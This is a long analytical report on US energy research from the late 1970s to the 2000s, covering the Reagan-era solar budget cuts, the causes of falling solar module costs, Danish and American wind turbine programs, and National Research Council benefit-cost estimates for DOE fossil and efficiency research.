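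Federal money had also paid for solar houses that were expensive and worked poorly. Many experts doubted the "power tower", a solar thermal plant with a field of mirrors aimed at a tower. Robert Walker, a Republican congressman who supported the cuts, often mentioned a solar doghouse that had received a grant of $8,000 or $9,000. Hayes agreed that there was waste, but denied that it amounted to $400 million of a $576 million budget.

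Walker compared the government's purchases to the aviation industry buying the Wright brothers' airplane over and over. Hayes replied that the Defense Department had bought transistors that way, and that its repeated orders had made them cheap enough for ordinary customers. Neither comparison fits the block purchases, because the laboratory wanted a better module each time and bought relatively few. Walker's criticism applies better to the production goal in the 1978 act. In 1982 a solar system cost about $18 a watt, roughly ten times too much for grid-connected homes and utilities, and meeting the goal would have required billions of dollars in subsidies.

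But the cuts also reached the long-term research that the administration said it wanted. The department kept only one of the five lines of work it had planned on amorphous silicon, a material that might make very cheap solar cells. For fiscal 1983 it requested $96 million for all solar programs, but the White House budget office cut this to $72 million. Energy Secretary Edwards objected in a letter that the cuts would leave only "the most basic, generic kinds of research" and would stop work that had to be finished before companies could take over.

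### What GAO expected to happen

GAO, Congress's auditor, studied the likely effects of the cuts twice. Its *Industry Views on the Effect of Proposed Budget Reductions on the Ability* (September 1981) reported that companies dependent on federal programs expected the cuts to hurt them, while companies funded mostly with private money expected little or no harm. Most interviewees thought American technology was still ahead of its foreign competitors but might not stay ahead.

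The second report, from March 1982, was more detailed. GAO spoke to 19 companies, the laboratories that ran the program and several investment firms. It assumed that funding would stay at the 1982 level of $74 million, although the administration had already requested only $27 million for the following year.

| Subject | Situation in 1982 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an installed system, in 1980 dollars | About $18 a watt | $1.40 not reached by 1988, but possible between 1992 and 1995 |
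| US production | 5 megawatts in 1981 | 8 to 9 megawatts in 1982; growth of at least 50 percent a year |
| Production goal of 2,000 megawatts a year | Far behind schedule | Practically no chance by 1988, but possible in the early 1990s |
| US leadership | About 85 percent of the world market in 1979 and 1980 | Increasingly hard to keep, with Japan the main threat |
| Small companies | Five of nine in difficulty | Few if any would survive further cuts |

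GAO concluded that the cuts might delay economical solar power by only four to seven years. Companies would keep working on the technology but would not replace the lost federal research. Fewer than 17 percent planned to spend more on research to make up for the cuts, because the work was risky and would take too long to pay off.

Japan was a concern because it was spending $5.7 million on amorphous silicon, twice what the United States spent after the cuts, and its companies were learning to manufacture the cells by putting them in consumer products. Those companies already sold electronic components worldwide.

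GAO relied heavily on people who had just lost federal money, yet they seem to have overestimated how quickly the industry would grow without it, rather than exaggerated the damage. The production forecasts also varied widely. Growth of 50 percent a year would have raised output from 5 megawatts in 1981 to about 190 in 1990, but one industry representative thought 1,000 was possible by then. American output was only about 8 megawatts in 1985, compared with the 25 that 50 percent growth would have produced.

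### What survived

The photovoltaic program kept some of its advanced research, which fit the administration's view of government's role. The flat-plate project continued on a smaller budget until September 1986. At least one company took over as the administration had hoped. Union Carbide used its own money to build a plant that could purify 1,200 metric tons of silicon a year, with a process the project had helped develop.

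The Solar Energy Research Institute survived partly because its supporters in Congress earmarked money for it. It also changed its work to fit the new policy. In late 1981 Edwards released $9.5 million of unspent money for a permanent test laboratory, but only after the institute had reorganized around long-term, high-risk research.

Congress was less successful in protecting a bank meant to subsidize loans for solar equipment and energy conservation. It had authorized $825 million for the bank, but the administration persuaded it to take back the first $122 million before the bank opened. Congress then provided $22 million for fiscal 1982 and refused to cancel that money. Moore doubted that such a small sum would interest the banks and local governments expected to handle the loans.

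The tax credits lasted longest of the major subsidies. In 1981, homeowners could take 40 percent of the cost of a solar system off their federal taxes, and businesses could take 25 percent. Walker's committee staff expected the credits to be worth about $10 billion by 1986, far more per year than the government had ever spent on solar research. Because solar electricity was still expensive, the credits mostly helped companies that sold equipment for heating water and buildings.

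Supporters of the cuts had pointed to the credits as proof that the government was not abandoning solar energy, so it was awkward when, in September 1981, Reagan raised the possibility of repealing the credits. Strong opposition in Congress apparently persuaded the administration to drop the idea, though companies complained that the threat alone had hurt business.

The credits expired on December 31, 1985. The House had voted to phase them out over three years, but the Senate did not agree. In February 1986, the Los Angeles Times article *Solar Energy Industry Faces Eclipse* quoted the new president of the trade association, who expected the $1 billion industry to shrink by at least 60 percent. He had already laid off a quarter of his staff. Oil and gas prices were also falling, and a San Diego dealer said that public awareness of energy problems had "diminished to practically nothing at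 all".

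## Solar cells and wind turbines after the US cuts

By 1986 the United States had cut its solar research and let its solar tax credits expire. Solar cells kept getting cheaper, but other countries led most of the later mass production, and Denmark took the lead in wind turbines. Japan, Germany and Denmark went through the same oil shocks but had different policies, so comparing them with the United States gives a rough idea of how much the American cuts mattered.

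### Solar power in Japan, Germany and China

In *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, Nemet (2019) examines how solar power became cheap and why it took so long. *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap*, a 2025 Inside Climate News interview about the book's second edition, summarizes his account. American and Japanese programs supported the technology in the 1970s, German subsidies created a large market for it in the 2000s, and Chinese companies then learned to make it on a far larger scale.

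Japan's Sunshine Project, a government research program, had much the same motive as its American counterpart. Japan wanted to rely less on foreign oil, according to WPR, a Wisconsin radio network. Japanese electronics companies also found early customers for solar cells. Sharp made tiny cells for calculators and larger panels to light offshore oil platforms, according to e-mc2.gr's *What Drove Solar PV Price Reductions?*, a review of Nemet's book. A calculator needs so little power that the price per watt hardly matters. Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, argues that demand for products like these, and for power at telecom relay stations and houses far from the grid, kept the industry growing from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, when energy was cheap and alternatives to oil seemed less urgent.

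In the 1990s the Japanese government subsidized rooftop solar panels through a ten-year program. It planned to phase out the subsidy in steps, so companies could predict demand fairly well and risk building larger factories. Nemet thinks this worked better than California's incentives of the early 1980s, which were generous but could disappear suddenly.

In the 2000s, Germany's renewable energy law copied many features of the Japanese program. The German market grew large enough for toolmakers to build machines specifically for solar factories. China later added subsidies of its own, and by 2025 it had about 85 percent of the world's solar manufacturing. American companies held the same share of the world market in 1979 and 1980.

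The average world price of a solar module fell by 75 percent between 2017 and 2025. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) puts the cost of making a typical module at $1.08 a watt in 2012, in 2015 dollars. Even if the price had stayed at that level until 2017, it would have dropped to about 27 cents by 2025, and the real figure was probably lower. Solar power supplied 7 or 8 percent of the world's electricity by then, which takes roughly 2,000 gigawatts of panels if the world uses about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year and a typical panel averages an eighth of its peak output.

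### What later manufacturers took from the American program

Nemet's 2012 history reports that almost all of the twenty most important improvements in solar cells were made between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Most came from the United States, which spent more than a billion dollars on photovoltaic research in that decade.

One lasting technique from those years is sealing the cells inside a module with EVA, a clear plastic. Nemet dates it to 1975 and lists it among 17 breakthroughs. Nemet (2005), in *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model*, still counted EVA among the main materials in a module, along with silicon, glass and aluminum.

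Larger wafers, the thin slices of silicon that become cells, are more directly linked to the American program. Kavlak and colleagues attribute them to research on growing and casting bigger crystals, citing the ten-year report of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's flat-plate project. The typical wafer grew from 90 square centimeters in 1980 to 243 in 2012.

Manufacturers also borrowed a good deal from other industries, including surplus silicon from computer chip makers and the wire saws they used to slice it, which came from the tire industry. Germany modeled its subsidy on Japan's. The American program seems to have contributed more to the cell than to the factories and markets that made it cheap, and other countries might have found some of the same improvements later.

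### The forecasts of 1981–82

GAO's 1982 report was right that the United States would struggle to keep its lead, but it was much too optimistic about prices. GAO thought an installed solar system might cost $1.40 a watt in 1980 dollars between 1992 and 1995, or about $3.50 to $4 in 2015 dollars, depending on the price index. In 2001 the module alone cost $4.08 a watt. Nemet puts the cost of a complete American system at more than $10 a watt in 1998 and $6.20 in 2010, still well above what GAO had thought possible by 1995.

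GAO also thought American companies might be making 2,000 megawatts of modules a year by the early 1990s. But total installations worldwide had only recently reached 2,000 megawatts when prices rose in the mid-2000s.

The flat-plate project aimed to bring the price of modules down to 50 cents a watt by 1985, which is a little over $2 in 2015 dollars. Manufacturers reached that price sometime between 2001 and 2012, at least 16 years late.

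The Reagan administration's cuts probably explain some of the delay, but GAO had already accounted for the first of them. It could not have foreseen the 1986 collapse in oil prices.

Later forecasters were too pessimistic about solar prices. In a 2019 presentation of his book, Nemet showed that solar power had become cheaper than even the most optimistic expert had predicted. In a 2005 paper, he had calculated that if past trends continued, modules would reach 30 cents a watt in 2039 or 2067, depending on which of two sets of price data he used. The price had almost certainly fallen below that level by 2025.

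### Why modules became cheaper

Economists often describe falling costs with an experience curve, which relates the cost of a product to the total amount ever made. The cost of solar modules has fallen by about 20 percent with every doubling of total production since the 1970s. But the curve does not show what caused the decline, because research, factory size and practice on the production line all increased along with output.

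Nemet (2006), in *Beyond the learning curve*, tried instead to calculate the effect of each technical change. Kavlak and colleagues developed this approach further. They start with an equation for the cost of a module, which in simplified form is:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per module × yield)

Yield is the share of production that is free of faults. Each term depends on measurable quantities, such as wafer thickness or the price of silicon. Kavlak and colleagues put data for 1980, 2001 and 2012 into the equation, then calculate how much each variable contributed to the change in cost.

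This last step is difficult because the variables multiply one another. Better cells, for example, save more money when silicon is expensive. Kavlak and colleagues therefore average each type of cost over the period using the logarithmic mean, which makes the contributions of all the variables add up to exactly the total drop in cost. From 1980 to 2001 these averages are $3.48 a watt for silicon, $3.91 for other materials and $4.94 for factory costs, or $12.33 in total. Module efficiency rose from 8 to 13 percent, and the natural logarithm of 13/8 is 0.486. Multiplying 0.486 by $12.33 gives about $6, so efficiency accounts for roughly a quarter of the $25 drop.

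They then attribute each change to research, economies of scale or "learning by doing", meaning small improvements from repeating the same work.

| Variable | Change, 1980–2012 | Share of cost reduction | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 8% to 15.2% | 23% | Research |
| Other materials | Cheaper and used more sparingly | 21% | Half research, half scale |
| Silicon price | $126 to $26 a kilogram | 16% | Mostly the chip industry; scale after 2001 |
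| Silicon used | Wafers 500 to 180 micrometers thick, with less waste | 14% | Research |
| Wafer area | 90 to 243 square centimeters | 11% | Research |
| Factory size | 1 to 1,000 megawatts a year | 11% | Scale |
| Yield | 75% to 95% | 7% | Learning by doing |
| Other factory costs | Slightly higher overall | −4% | Other |

In total, research accounts for 59 percent of the reduction, scale for 22 percent and learning by doing for 7 percent. Kavlak and colleagues also estimate that policies to expand the market, such as the German and Japanese subsidies, caused about 60 percent of the reduction. This figure overlaps with the one for research because they credit market policies with half the gains from research, as well as all the gains from scale and learning. They include half the research gains because companies paid for about half of the research and would have had little reason to do so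 without customers.

That leaves about 30 percent for public research, but the even split is a guess based on spending. Public research may have achieved more or less per dollar than company research. The figure also covers public research in every country, not just the United States.

About $25 of the $28 reduction came before 2001, when solar power was still a niche product, so the overall shares mostly describe those years. The shares changed from 2001 to 2012, as modules approached competitive prices. Research and scale each contributed somewhat more than 40 percent in that period, with larger factories alone accounting for 36 percent.

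The two studies disagree sharply about the effect of factory size on costs before 2001. Nemet's 2005 paper, an earlier version of the 2006 article, attributes 43 percent of the cost reduction from 1980 to 2001 to larger factories, while Kavlak and colleagues attribute 8 percent. Nemet estimated that the average factory's output in watts grew about 110-fold, and applied the savings to all costs. Kavlak and colleagues assumed larger factories at the start and counted modules instead of watts, so that better cells would not make a factory look bigger. By their measure, factories grew less than fivefold. They also applied the savings only to costs such as labor, electricity and equipment.

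The later study's approach avoids some double counting, but it still depends on limited data about factories in 1980. In both studies, efficiency was important (30 percent in Nemet's and 24 percent in the later one) and learning by doing played a small part.

The fall in prices during the American boom itself is harder to explain. Nemet's model explains less than half of the drop from 1975 to 1979, and he thinks a change in customers caused much of the rest. Satellites used 96 percent of solar modules in 1974 but only 36 percent in 1979, and their modules cost more than twice as much per watt as those used on the ground. The average price would therefore have fallen even without better technology. This shift does not explain why the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's prices also fell, because it bought modules for use on the ground.

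### Large American turbines and small Danish ones

NASA was looking for new work after the moon landings, and it began a wind program in response to the oil embargo. With money from the Department of Energy, it hired aerospace and engineering companies to design very large turbines, expecting that their size would make the electricity cheap. *An overview of the history of wind turbine development* (Gipe and Möllerström, 2022) compares these turbines with others of the time.

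| Turbine | Country | Installed | Power (kilowatts) | Rotor diameter (meters) | Hours of operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mod-0A, New Mexico | US | 1977 | 200 | 38 | 13,045 |
| Mod-1 | US | 1979 | 2,000 | 61 | None recorded |
| Mod-2, California | US | 1982 | 2,500 | 91 | 8,658 |
| WTS-4 | US | 1982 | 4,000 | 79 | 7,200 |
| Mod-5b | US | 1987 | 3,200 | 98 | 20,561 |
| Growian | Germany | 1983 | 3,000 | 100 | 420 |
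| Nibe B | Denmark | 1980 | 630 | 40 | 29,400 |
| Tvind | Denmark | 1978 | 1,000 | 54 | 103,000 |

General Electric's Mod-1 turbine has no recorded operating hours, but it did run, and people in the valleys below complained about the noise. The Mod-2 in California was available to run only 37 percent of the time, and the utility that owned it eventually demolished the tower with explosives. NASA had built large machines without first making smaller ones reliable. Each turbine needed specialized parts and equipment, so repairs were slow and expensive.

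Denmark could not afford a program like this. In 1976 a carpenter, Christian Riisager, began selling 22-kilowatt turbines, with about a hundredth of the power of a Mod-2. Other small companies built similar machines from mass-produced generators, gearboxes and brakes. Vestas had made farm equipment before turbines, and one of its main competitors had made irrigation equipment.

Teachers, students and volunteers at a Danish school built the Tvind turbine listed in the table, with help from professional engineers. They used a ship's propeller shaft and adapted a German method of attaching fiberglass blades. They also designed a smaller blade and shared it. A young entrepreneur, Erik Grove-Nielsen, bought the mold and sold blades to anyone who wanted to build a turbine.

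In the fall of 1978, two turbines with Grove-Nielsen's blades spun out of control and destroyed themselves. He stopped production until he had a blade with a tip that turned sideways automatically when the rotor went too fast. Gipe and Möllerström think this brake may have been the most important technical reason for the success of Danish turbines. The failure cost little because the turbines were small. Danish companies moved from 22-kilowatt turbines to 30 and then 55 kilowatts by 1981. Manufacturers did not sell turbines as large as Growian until the late 1990s.

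Gipe and Möllerström clearly admire the Danish activists and say less about the government's part. Neij and Andersen (2012), in *A Comparative Assessment of Wind Turbine Innovation and Diffusion Policies*, give the government more credit. The Danish government opened a test station at the Risø National Laboratory in 1978, and in 1979 it began subsidizing turbine purchases and the electricity the turbines produced. Risø certified turbines and helped manufacturers fix their designs, much as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory did with its solar modules.

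### The California market

The United States also supported small turbines and had many companies trying to build them. Generous subsidies started a rush to put up wind farms in California in the early 1980s. By 1986 the state had 1,200 megawatts of wind capacity, about 90 percent of the world's total.

American manufacturers hurried to meet the demand with designs they had not tested enough. Neij and Andersen cite a finding that only 38 percent of American-made turbines worked properly in 1985, compared with 98 percent of Danish ones. The Danish figure covers only turbines that were operating well, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Wind-Works' *IV. European Experience* reports that European companies, most of them Danish, shipped more than 2,000 turbines to the United States that year. American subsidies thus helped build the Danish industry.

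The market collapsed in 1985–86, when subsidies shrank and many turbines were performing badly. Few Danish manufacturers escaped bankruptcy, according to Gipe and Möllerström, but the industry returned to its home market, where sales grew steadily for the next decade, and then expanded into Germany. The cost per kilowatt of a Danish turbine fell only 5 percent between 1980 and 1985, but by 2000 it was half what it had been in 1980. The cost of the electricity fell further, by 70 percent, because the turbines had also become larger and more efficient.

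### Whether steady funding made the difference

According to Sovacool and Sawin (2012), Denmark spent the least on wind research of the countries they compared but innovated faster than Germany, Spain and the United States. This counts against the idea that Japan and Denmark succeeded because they kept funding research after the United States stopped, at least for wind power. Germany's money went into Growian, a large turbine that ran for the equivalent of about 18 days. A steadier American budget might also have paid for more Mod-2 turbines.

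Subsidies and testing were not enough either. The Netherlands had both by 1981, but its test station did not help manufacturers improve their turbines, and Dutch companies learned less from one another than Danish ones did.

Solar manufacturing also depended on which industries a country already had. Japan had electronics companies such as Sharp. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, describes Japan and Germany as manufacturing powerhouses with growing solar industries when American support faded. Japan also had very little oil, which gave it a stronger reason to continue with solar when oil prices fell. China became the dominant producer long after the oil shocks, so its success cannot be due to steady funding since the 1970s.

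There is better evidence that steady demand matters. Denmark's wind industry could rebuild after the California crash, even though many of its manufacturers had gone bankrupt, because it had customers at home. Japanese companies could plan around a subsidy with a known end date. Companies build large factories only if they expect to sell what the factories make, and factory size was the largest reason modules became cheaper after 2001. But the countries with steady demand also had reliable designs or experienced manufacturers, and there are too few such countries to separate these causes.

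Nemet also recommends long-term commitment to research, partly because it persuades people to spend their careers on a new technology. One of his examples is Project Independence. The government cut most of the research within ten years of Nixon's speech, but people who entered the field in the 1970s did not know that would happen, and Nemet suggests that the apparent commitment helped produce the breakthroughs of that decade.

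## Benefit-cost studies of Department of Energy research

When Congress funded the Department of Energy for fiscal 2000, a House subcommittee asked what the country had gained from two decades of research on fossil fuels and energy efficiency. To answer, the National Research Council appointed a committee that compared costs and results in 39 case studies. The two fields had received $22.3 billion (in 2000 dollars) since 1978, about a quarter of the department's spending on energy research. The study did not cover nuclear, solar or wind power.

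The committee estimated that fossil energy programs from fiscal 1978 to 1985 cost $6.0 billion and returned $3.4 billion, in 1999 dollars, while those from 1986 to 2000 cost $4.5 billion and returned $7.4 billion. This suggests that the government wasted much of its crisis funding for fossil energy. Efficiency programs, however, returned about $30 billion on a budget of about $7 billion, almost entirely from three small projects for buildings that began during the boom.

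### The benefits matrix

The committee sorted benefits into a table with rows for economic, environmental and security benefits and columns for realized, option and knowledge benefits. A realized benefit comes from a finished technology that makes commercial sense under current prices and laws. An option benefit comes from a finished technology that doesn't make commercial sense yet but might if, say, oil became much more expensive. A knowledge benefit is anything else useful that people learned, including from failed projects.

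Direct liquefaction, one way of turning coal into liquid fuel, counts as an option. The process works, but the committee thought it would need oil prices to stay above $45 a barrel, and possibly well above that. If the process had never worked, the research would have counted only as knowledge.

The National Research Council's efficiency cases include a clear success and a clear failure. The success was a better compressor, the part that uses most of a refrigerator's electricity. The Department of Energy spent $1.6 million on it from 1978 to 1981, mostly through a contract with a manufacturer, and the prototype was 44 percent more efficient than the compressors then in common use.

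The failure was a heat pump for houses and small commercial buildings, driven by a gas-fired Stirling engine, which runs on heat applied from outside the cylinder. The department spent $30.2 million on it between 1977 and 1992. The first design did not work. A later one met its efficiency goals, but reducing its cost would have taken much more money, and venture capitalists weren't interested.

| Benefit | Refrigerator compressors | Stirling heat pump |
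|---|---|---|
| Realized, economic | About $7 billion | None, against at least $44 million in public and private costs |
| Realized, environmental | Less pollution from power plants | None |
| Realized, security | More reliable electricity supply | None |
| Option | Minimal, because the technology was already in use | Minimal, though a company could revive the design |
| Knowledge | Methods that manufacturers also used in air conditioners | Magnetic couplings that a company applied to an artificial heart pump |

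The committee did not try to put a dollar value on options or knowledge, and it kept environmental benefits separate. Its benefit-cost ratios therefore include only the first row of this table. Defenders of synthetic fuels valued them as insurance against expensive oil, but the $3.4 billion does not include that value.

### How the committee counted savings

The committee explained its rules in *Framework for the Study*, a chapter of the same report. It compared each technology with the next-best one a buyer could have chosen, not with the older equipment most people still owned. It counted the full working life of everything installed by 2000 or likely to be installed by 2005. It ignored jobs because the same money spent elsewhere would have created jobs too.

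For most technologies, it also assumed that without the program, companies would have brought the same thing to market five years later. It called this a conservative standard and did not claim to have worked out the real delay in each case.

The committee applied these rules to refrigerators. In 1979 the average new refrigerator used 1,365 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, and by 1990 it used 916. On the advice of two experts, the committee credited half of the drop to better compressors. A refrigerator sold in 1990 therefore saved about 225 kilowatt-hours a year because of its compressor, or about 4,500 over a 20-year life. At an illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is worth $360. The committee subtracted $85, probably too much, for the more expensive compressor, leaving about $275.

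The savings from all refrigerators sold from 1981 to 1990 totaled about $9 billion. But if the same improvements had arrived five years later without the program, a refrigerator sold in 1990 would still have had a 1985 compressor. Crediting the program only with the additional savings from getting the improvements earlier reduced the total to $7 billion.

By the National Research Council's figures, the five-year rule made a much bigger difference to the other two building projects. The figures are in 1999 dollars, after subtracting the extra cost of the better equipment.

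| Project | Department's research cost | Savings before the five-year rule | Savings after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator compressors | $1.6 million | $9 billion | $7 billion |
| Electronic ballasts for fluorescent lights | $6 million | $32 billion | $15 billion |
| Low-emissivity window glass | $4 million | $37 billion | $8 billion |
| Total | $11.6 million | $78 billion | $30 billion |

This rule of thumb removed more than 60 percent of the savings. That may have been too much for refrigerators, because the committee's notes suggest that without the program, better compressors would have arrived about ten years later rather than five.

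### Three small projects for buildings

A ballast starts a fluorescent light and then limits the current through it. The magnetic ballasts of the 1970s were cheap and long-lasting, but fluorescent lights are more efficient at much higher frequencies, which require electronics. The major manufacturers had considered electronic ballasts and rejected them, because making them would have meant replacing factories that were not yet paid off. None of these companies bid when the Department of Energy invited proposals in the late 1970s, so it gave contracts to three small businesses.

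Field tests of electronic ballasts in 1978 and 1979 found energy savings of about 25 percent, but also reliability problems. Two firms controlled nearly 90 percent of the market for magnetic ballasts. According to the National Research Council, one of them bought the new technology from a small company that the department had funded, then kept it off the market. The small company partly regained control in 1990, after six years of litigation and a $26 million damage award. By about 2000, electronic ballasts made up some 40 percent of ballast sales.

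Low-emissivity glass has a thin coating that lets in light but reduces heat loss. The $8 billion estimate covers only home heating. It leaves out commercial buildings and any savings on air conditioning, so it may be low.

Companies had little reason to develop energy-saving building products, such as better windows and lights, themselves. No American builder had more than 5 percent of the market, and builders cared mostly about the initial cost. Landlords who paid for these products would not get the savings if their tenants paid the energy bills, and tenants had no reason to improve a building they might soon leave. A few million dollars of public money could make a large difference in this market.

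These projects were also small enough to finish quickly. Funding ended in 1981 for the compressor and in 1983 for the ballasts, by which time both were ready for industry to take over. The department's budget for buildings research fell from $179 million in 1980 to $60 million in 1983. The cuts may have prevented similar projects, but nobody can measure how much those would have saved.

### How standards spread the technology

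Buyers and manufacturers often ignore efficient appliances, even when they would save money. Regulators helped with refrigerators by banning the sale of the least efficient models. The Department of Energy had spent about $775,000 to show that a full-featured refrigerator could use 60 percent less electricity than a conventional one, and to write software for comparing designs. California used such results to justify stricter limits, and Congress authorized national standards in 1987.

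The federal standards of 1990, 1993 and 2001 each required refrigerators to use about 30 percent less electricity than the average model of the time. The demonstration models helped regulators whether or not they sold well, because manufacturers could hardly call a standard impossible when a refrigerator already met it. Once companies had complied, further research could support the next standard. The average new refrigerator eventually used less than a third as much electricity as in 1974, although refrigerators had become larger.

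The National Research Council reports an estimate that these standards will save consumers another $15 billion. The committee left this out of the $7 billion for compressors, and therefore out of the $30 billion, because research was only one reason for the standards.

Standards did less to spread electronic ballasts. California set a limit in 1983 and four other states followed, but manufacturers could meet these limits with improved magnetic ballasts. A federal standard that would require electronic ballasts in nearly all new lighting came only in 2000, after companies had sold them widely.

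Fuel-economy standards for cars worked largely without the department's research. The rules Congress passed in 1975 contributed to a doubling of new cars' mileage within a decade, and manufacturers met them mostly by making cars lighter and improving existing technology. The department spent $231 million on Stirling engines and $300 million on gas turbines for cars, and abandoned both. Transportation received more than two fifths of the efficiency research budget but produced almost none of the $30 billion.

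### Fossil programs before and after 1986

A National Research Council committee analyzed 22 fossil energy programs and split their costs and benefits into the periods before and after the end of fiscal 1985. The programs returned about 57 cents per dollar in the earlier period and $1.64 in the later one. The committee credited the improvement to a calmer atmosphere and better management.

Its tables also allow a comparison by type of program, in billions of 1999 dollars. The benefits for the earlier period add up to $3.5 billion instead of $3.4 billion because of rounding.

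| Type of program | Cost, 1978–85 | Benefits, 1978–85 | Cost, 1986–2000 | Benefits, 1986–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal conversion and use | 3.97 | 0.8 | 2.18 | 0 |
| Electricity production | 1.18 | 0 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Oil and gas production | 0.78 | 2.7 | 0.68 | 3.4 |
| Pollution and waste | 0.09 | 0 | 0.32 | 4.0 |
| Total | 6.03 | 3.5 | 4.50 | 7.4 |

Oil and gas research returned more than three times its cost during the boom and about five times its cost afterward. Coal conversion and electricity research received most of the money in both periods but returned very little. Coal conversion did slightly better during the boom than afterward because a method of burning low-grade coal waste in Pennsylvania saved about $750 million.

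Most of the improvement after 1985 came from research on pollution and waste, including studies of the solid waste from coal plants. The department spent $77 million on these studies over the whole period. The results persuaded the Environmental Protection Agency that it could regulate the waste less strictly, which saved utilities $3 billion in disposal costs. This saving is a real benefit if the waste was as harmless as the research suggested, but it did not come from a new energy technology. Without that saving, the programs after 1985 would have returned about a dollar for every dollar spent.

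### Whether the crisis caused the poor returns

*Overall Findings and Recommendations*, the last chapter of the National Academies' report, blames a high-risk strategy that grew out of an atmosphere of crisis. The government tried to go straight from laboratory equipment to very large plants. More than 73 percent of fossil energy funding in 1978–81 was for making liquid and gas fuels, mainly from coal and shale. These programs were prone to cost overruns and yielded little of economic value.

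The committee's adjusted budget for coal research leaves out about $3.2 billion that the department spent from 1978 to 1982 on direct liquefaction and coal gasification, neither of which had produced significant realized benefits. Subtracting that sum from the cost of the earlier programs gives a return of about $1.20 for every dollar. Any set of investments has a better return without its worst performers, but these two technologies account for more than half of the spending.

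So much of the contrast comes from the type of project, which the government chose because of the crisis. But the crisis also led the government to fund research on natural gas and refrigerators, which turned out well. Unlike coal liquids, better refrigerators saved money whatever the price of oil, since utilities burned little oil to make electricity.

Oil prices collapsed in 1986, around the date that separates the two periods, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of haste. The National Academies concede that the liquid fuel programs might have looked better if prices had kept rising, as most people expected when the programs began. Even a well-planned program would have lost money on coal liquids at 1990s prices.

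Bad projects also continued after the alarm faded. The department spent more than $1 billion on magnetohydrodynamics, a method of generating electricity from hot, electrically charged gas. Its advisory board had wanted to drop the method in 1983, and the department eventually tried to end the program, but Congress kept funding it until 1993. The program produced no realized benefits or options, only some knowledge about materials and combustion.

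The National Research Council committee considered cost sharing a strong indicator of success. Magnetohydrodynamics fits this theory, since companies paid less than a tenth of the cost. Boom-era agreements were also loose. A company could count land and buildings it already owned as its contribution, or delay paying until the government had taken the early risks. But the committee's other figures don't fit the theory very well. Companies paid about 87 percent of the cost of oil shale research and 48 percent for direct liquefaction, neither of which had paid off. They paid only 5 percent for research on getting gas out of dense sandstone in the West, which returned about four times its cost.

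One reason is that most of the private money for shale came from Exxon and two other oil companies that were largely acting on their own. Cost sharing also doesn't help much when companies and the government rely on the same mistaken forecast.

### How reliable the figures are

The most difficult problem is attribution, or how much of a result would have come later or not at all without the department. The National Academies say the committee found no reliable way to calculate this in most cases. Its members listed the 22 most important advances in fossil energy and efficiency since 1978 and judged the department influential or dominant in nine. Companies had developed many of the others without the department's help.

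Natural gas research shows how difficult it is to attribute benefits. The department estimated that research on extracting methane from coal beds had produced about $600 million in benefits. The committee counted a third of that, because an industry research institute and a federal tax credit had been equally important. Splitting the benefits equally is reasonable, but it is not a measurement. If the gas would have stayed in the ground without the tax credit, the research alone was worth much less.

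The efficiency result has a fairly wide margin for error. If the savings are roughly proportional to how much earlier the technologies arrived, speeding them up by about 15 months, rather than five years, would have covered the entire $7.3 billion efficiency budget.

The committee also overstated the savings by valuing electricity at retail prices. It used the average residential price for refrigerators and the average commercial and industrial price for ballasts. Under the rules in the National Research Council's appendix, savings should be valued at the wholesale price, because using less electricity does not reduce the fixed cost of local power lines. Half of the $30 billion would still be twice the cost of the whole program.

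The efficiency program paid for itself even if all the research the committee didn't examine was worthless, because the committee compared the savings from its 17 cases with the cost of the whole program. Those cases cover only about a fifth of the efficiency budget, and committee members picked them because they knew the programs well, so famous successes had a better chance of inclusion. We therefore can't conclude that a typical efficiency project did well.

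The 22 fossil energy programs cost $10.5 billion, but Congress had appropriated about $15 billion to the office that ran them. Most of the difference went to overhead, equipment and maintenance. The programs' economic benefits of $10.9 billion slightly exceeded their cost but fell well short of the total appropriation.

The committee defended fossil research partly by pointing to cleaner air. It valued a reduction of about 26 million metric tons in nitrogen oxides, which cause smog and acid rain, at $2,300 a ton, or about $60 billion. That is far more than all the economic benefits, but it also includes the results of work by the Environmental Protection Agency and industry, and the committee did not estimate the department's share.

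### Discounting and the 2005 cutoff

The committee adjusted for inflation but did not discount later benefits, so a dollar saved in 2010 counts as much as a dollar spent in 1980. Most economists would count the later dollar for less, because the government could have put the money to other uses in the meantime. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a dollar saved 15 years after the spending is worth about 64 cents. If that were the average delay, the later fossil programs would only slightly more than break even, and the earlier ones would return about 37 cents on the dollar. The three building projects cost so little that discounting would hardly matter.

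The 2005 cutoff has the opposite effect. The committee thought that companies would eventually have developed any profitable technology on their own, so it did not credit the department with equipment installed after that year. This is sensible for refrigerators, which manufacturers were improving anyway, but less so for technologies that needed several decades of work. For example, the committee credited research on gas from eastern shale with about $600 million in benefits, a figure that predates most of the growth in shale gas.

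The cutoff also disadvantages the later programs more than those of the boom, because the later ones had less time to produce results. The department began funding a new generation of gas turbines in 1992, and the committee called the program very successful but expected no significant benefits from it until after 2005. A study covering more years might therefore show a wider contrast between the two periods, or a narrower one if boom-era shale research turned out to be worth far more.

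### Evaluations by the department and its laboratories

The committee depended on the Department of Energy for much of its data and often had to reduce the department's estimates. The most extreme case was DOE-2, a computer program that predicts how much energy a building will use. The department spent $23 million on it and claimed that it would save $90 billion through 2005. For this estimate, the department assumed that designers used the program for a quarter of new commercial buildings, based on a survey that only 2.6 percent of recipients answered.

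The National Research Council also interviewed three consulting engineers, who said that designers rarely used DOE-2 because it was difficult. Its main value was in helping officials write building codes. The committee concluded that the benefits were substantial but did not put a number on them. It pointed out that software does not save energy by itself. The department had counted savings from efficient windows and lamps that it was claiming elsewhere.

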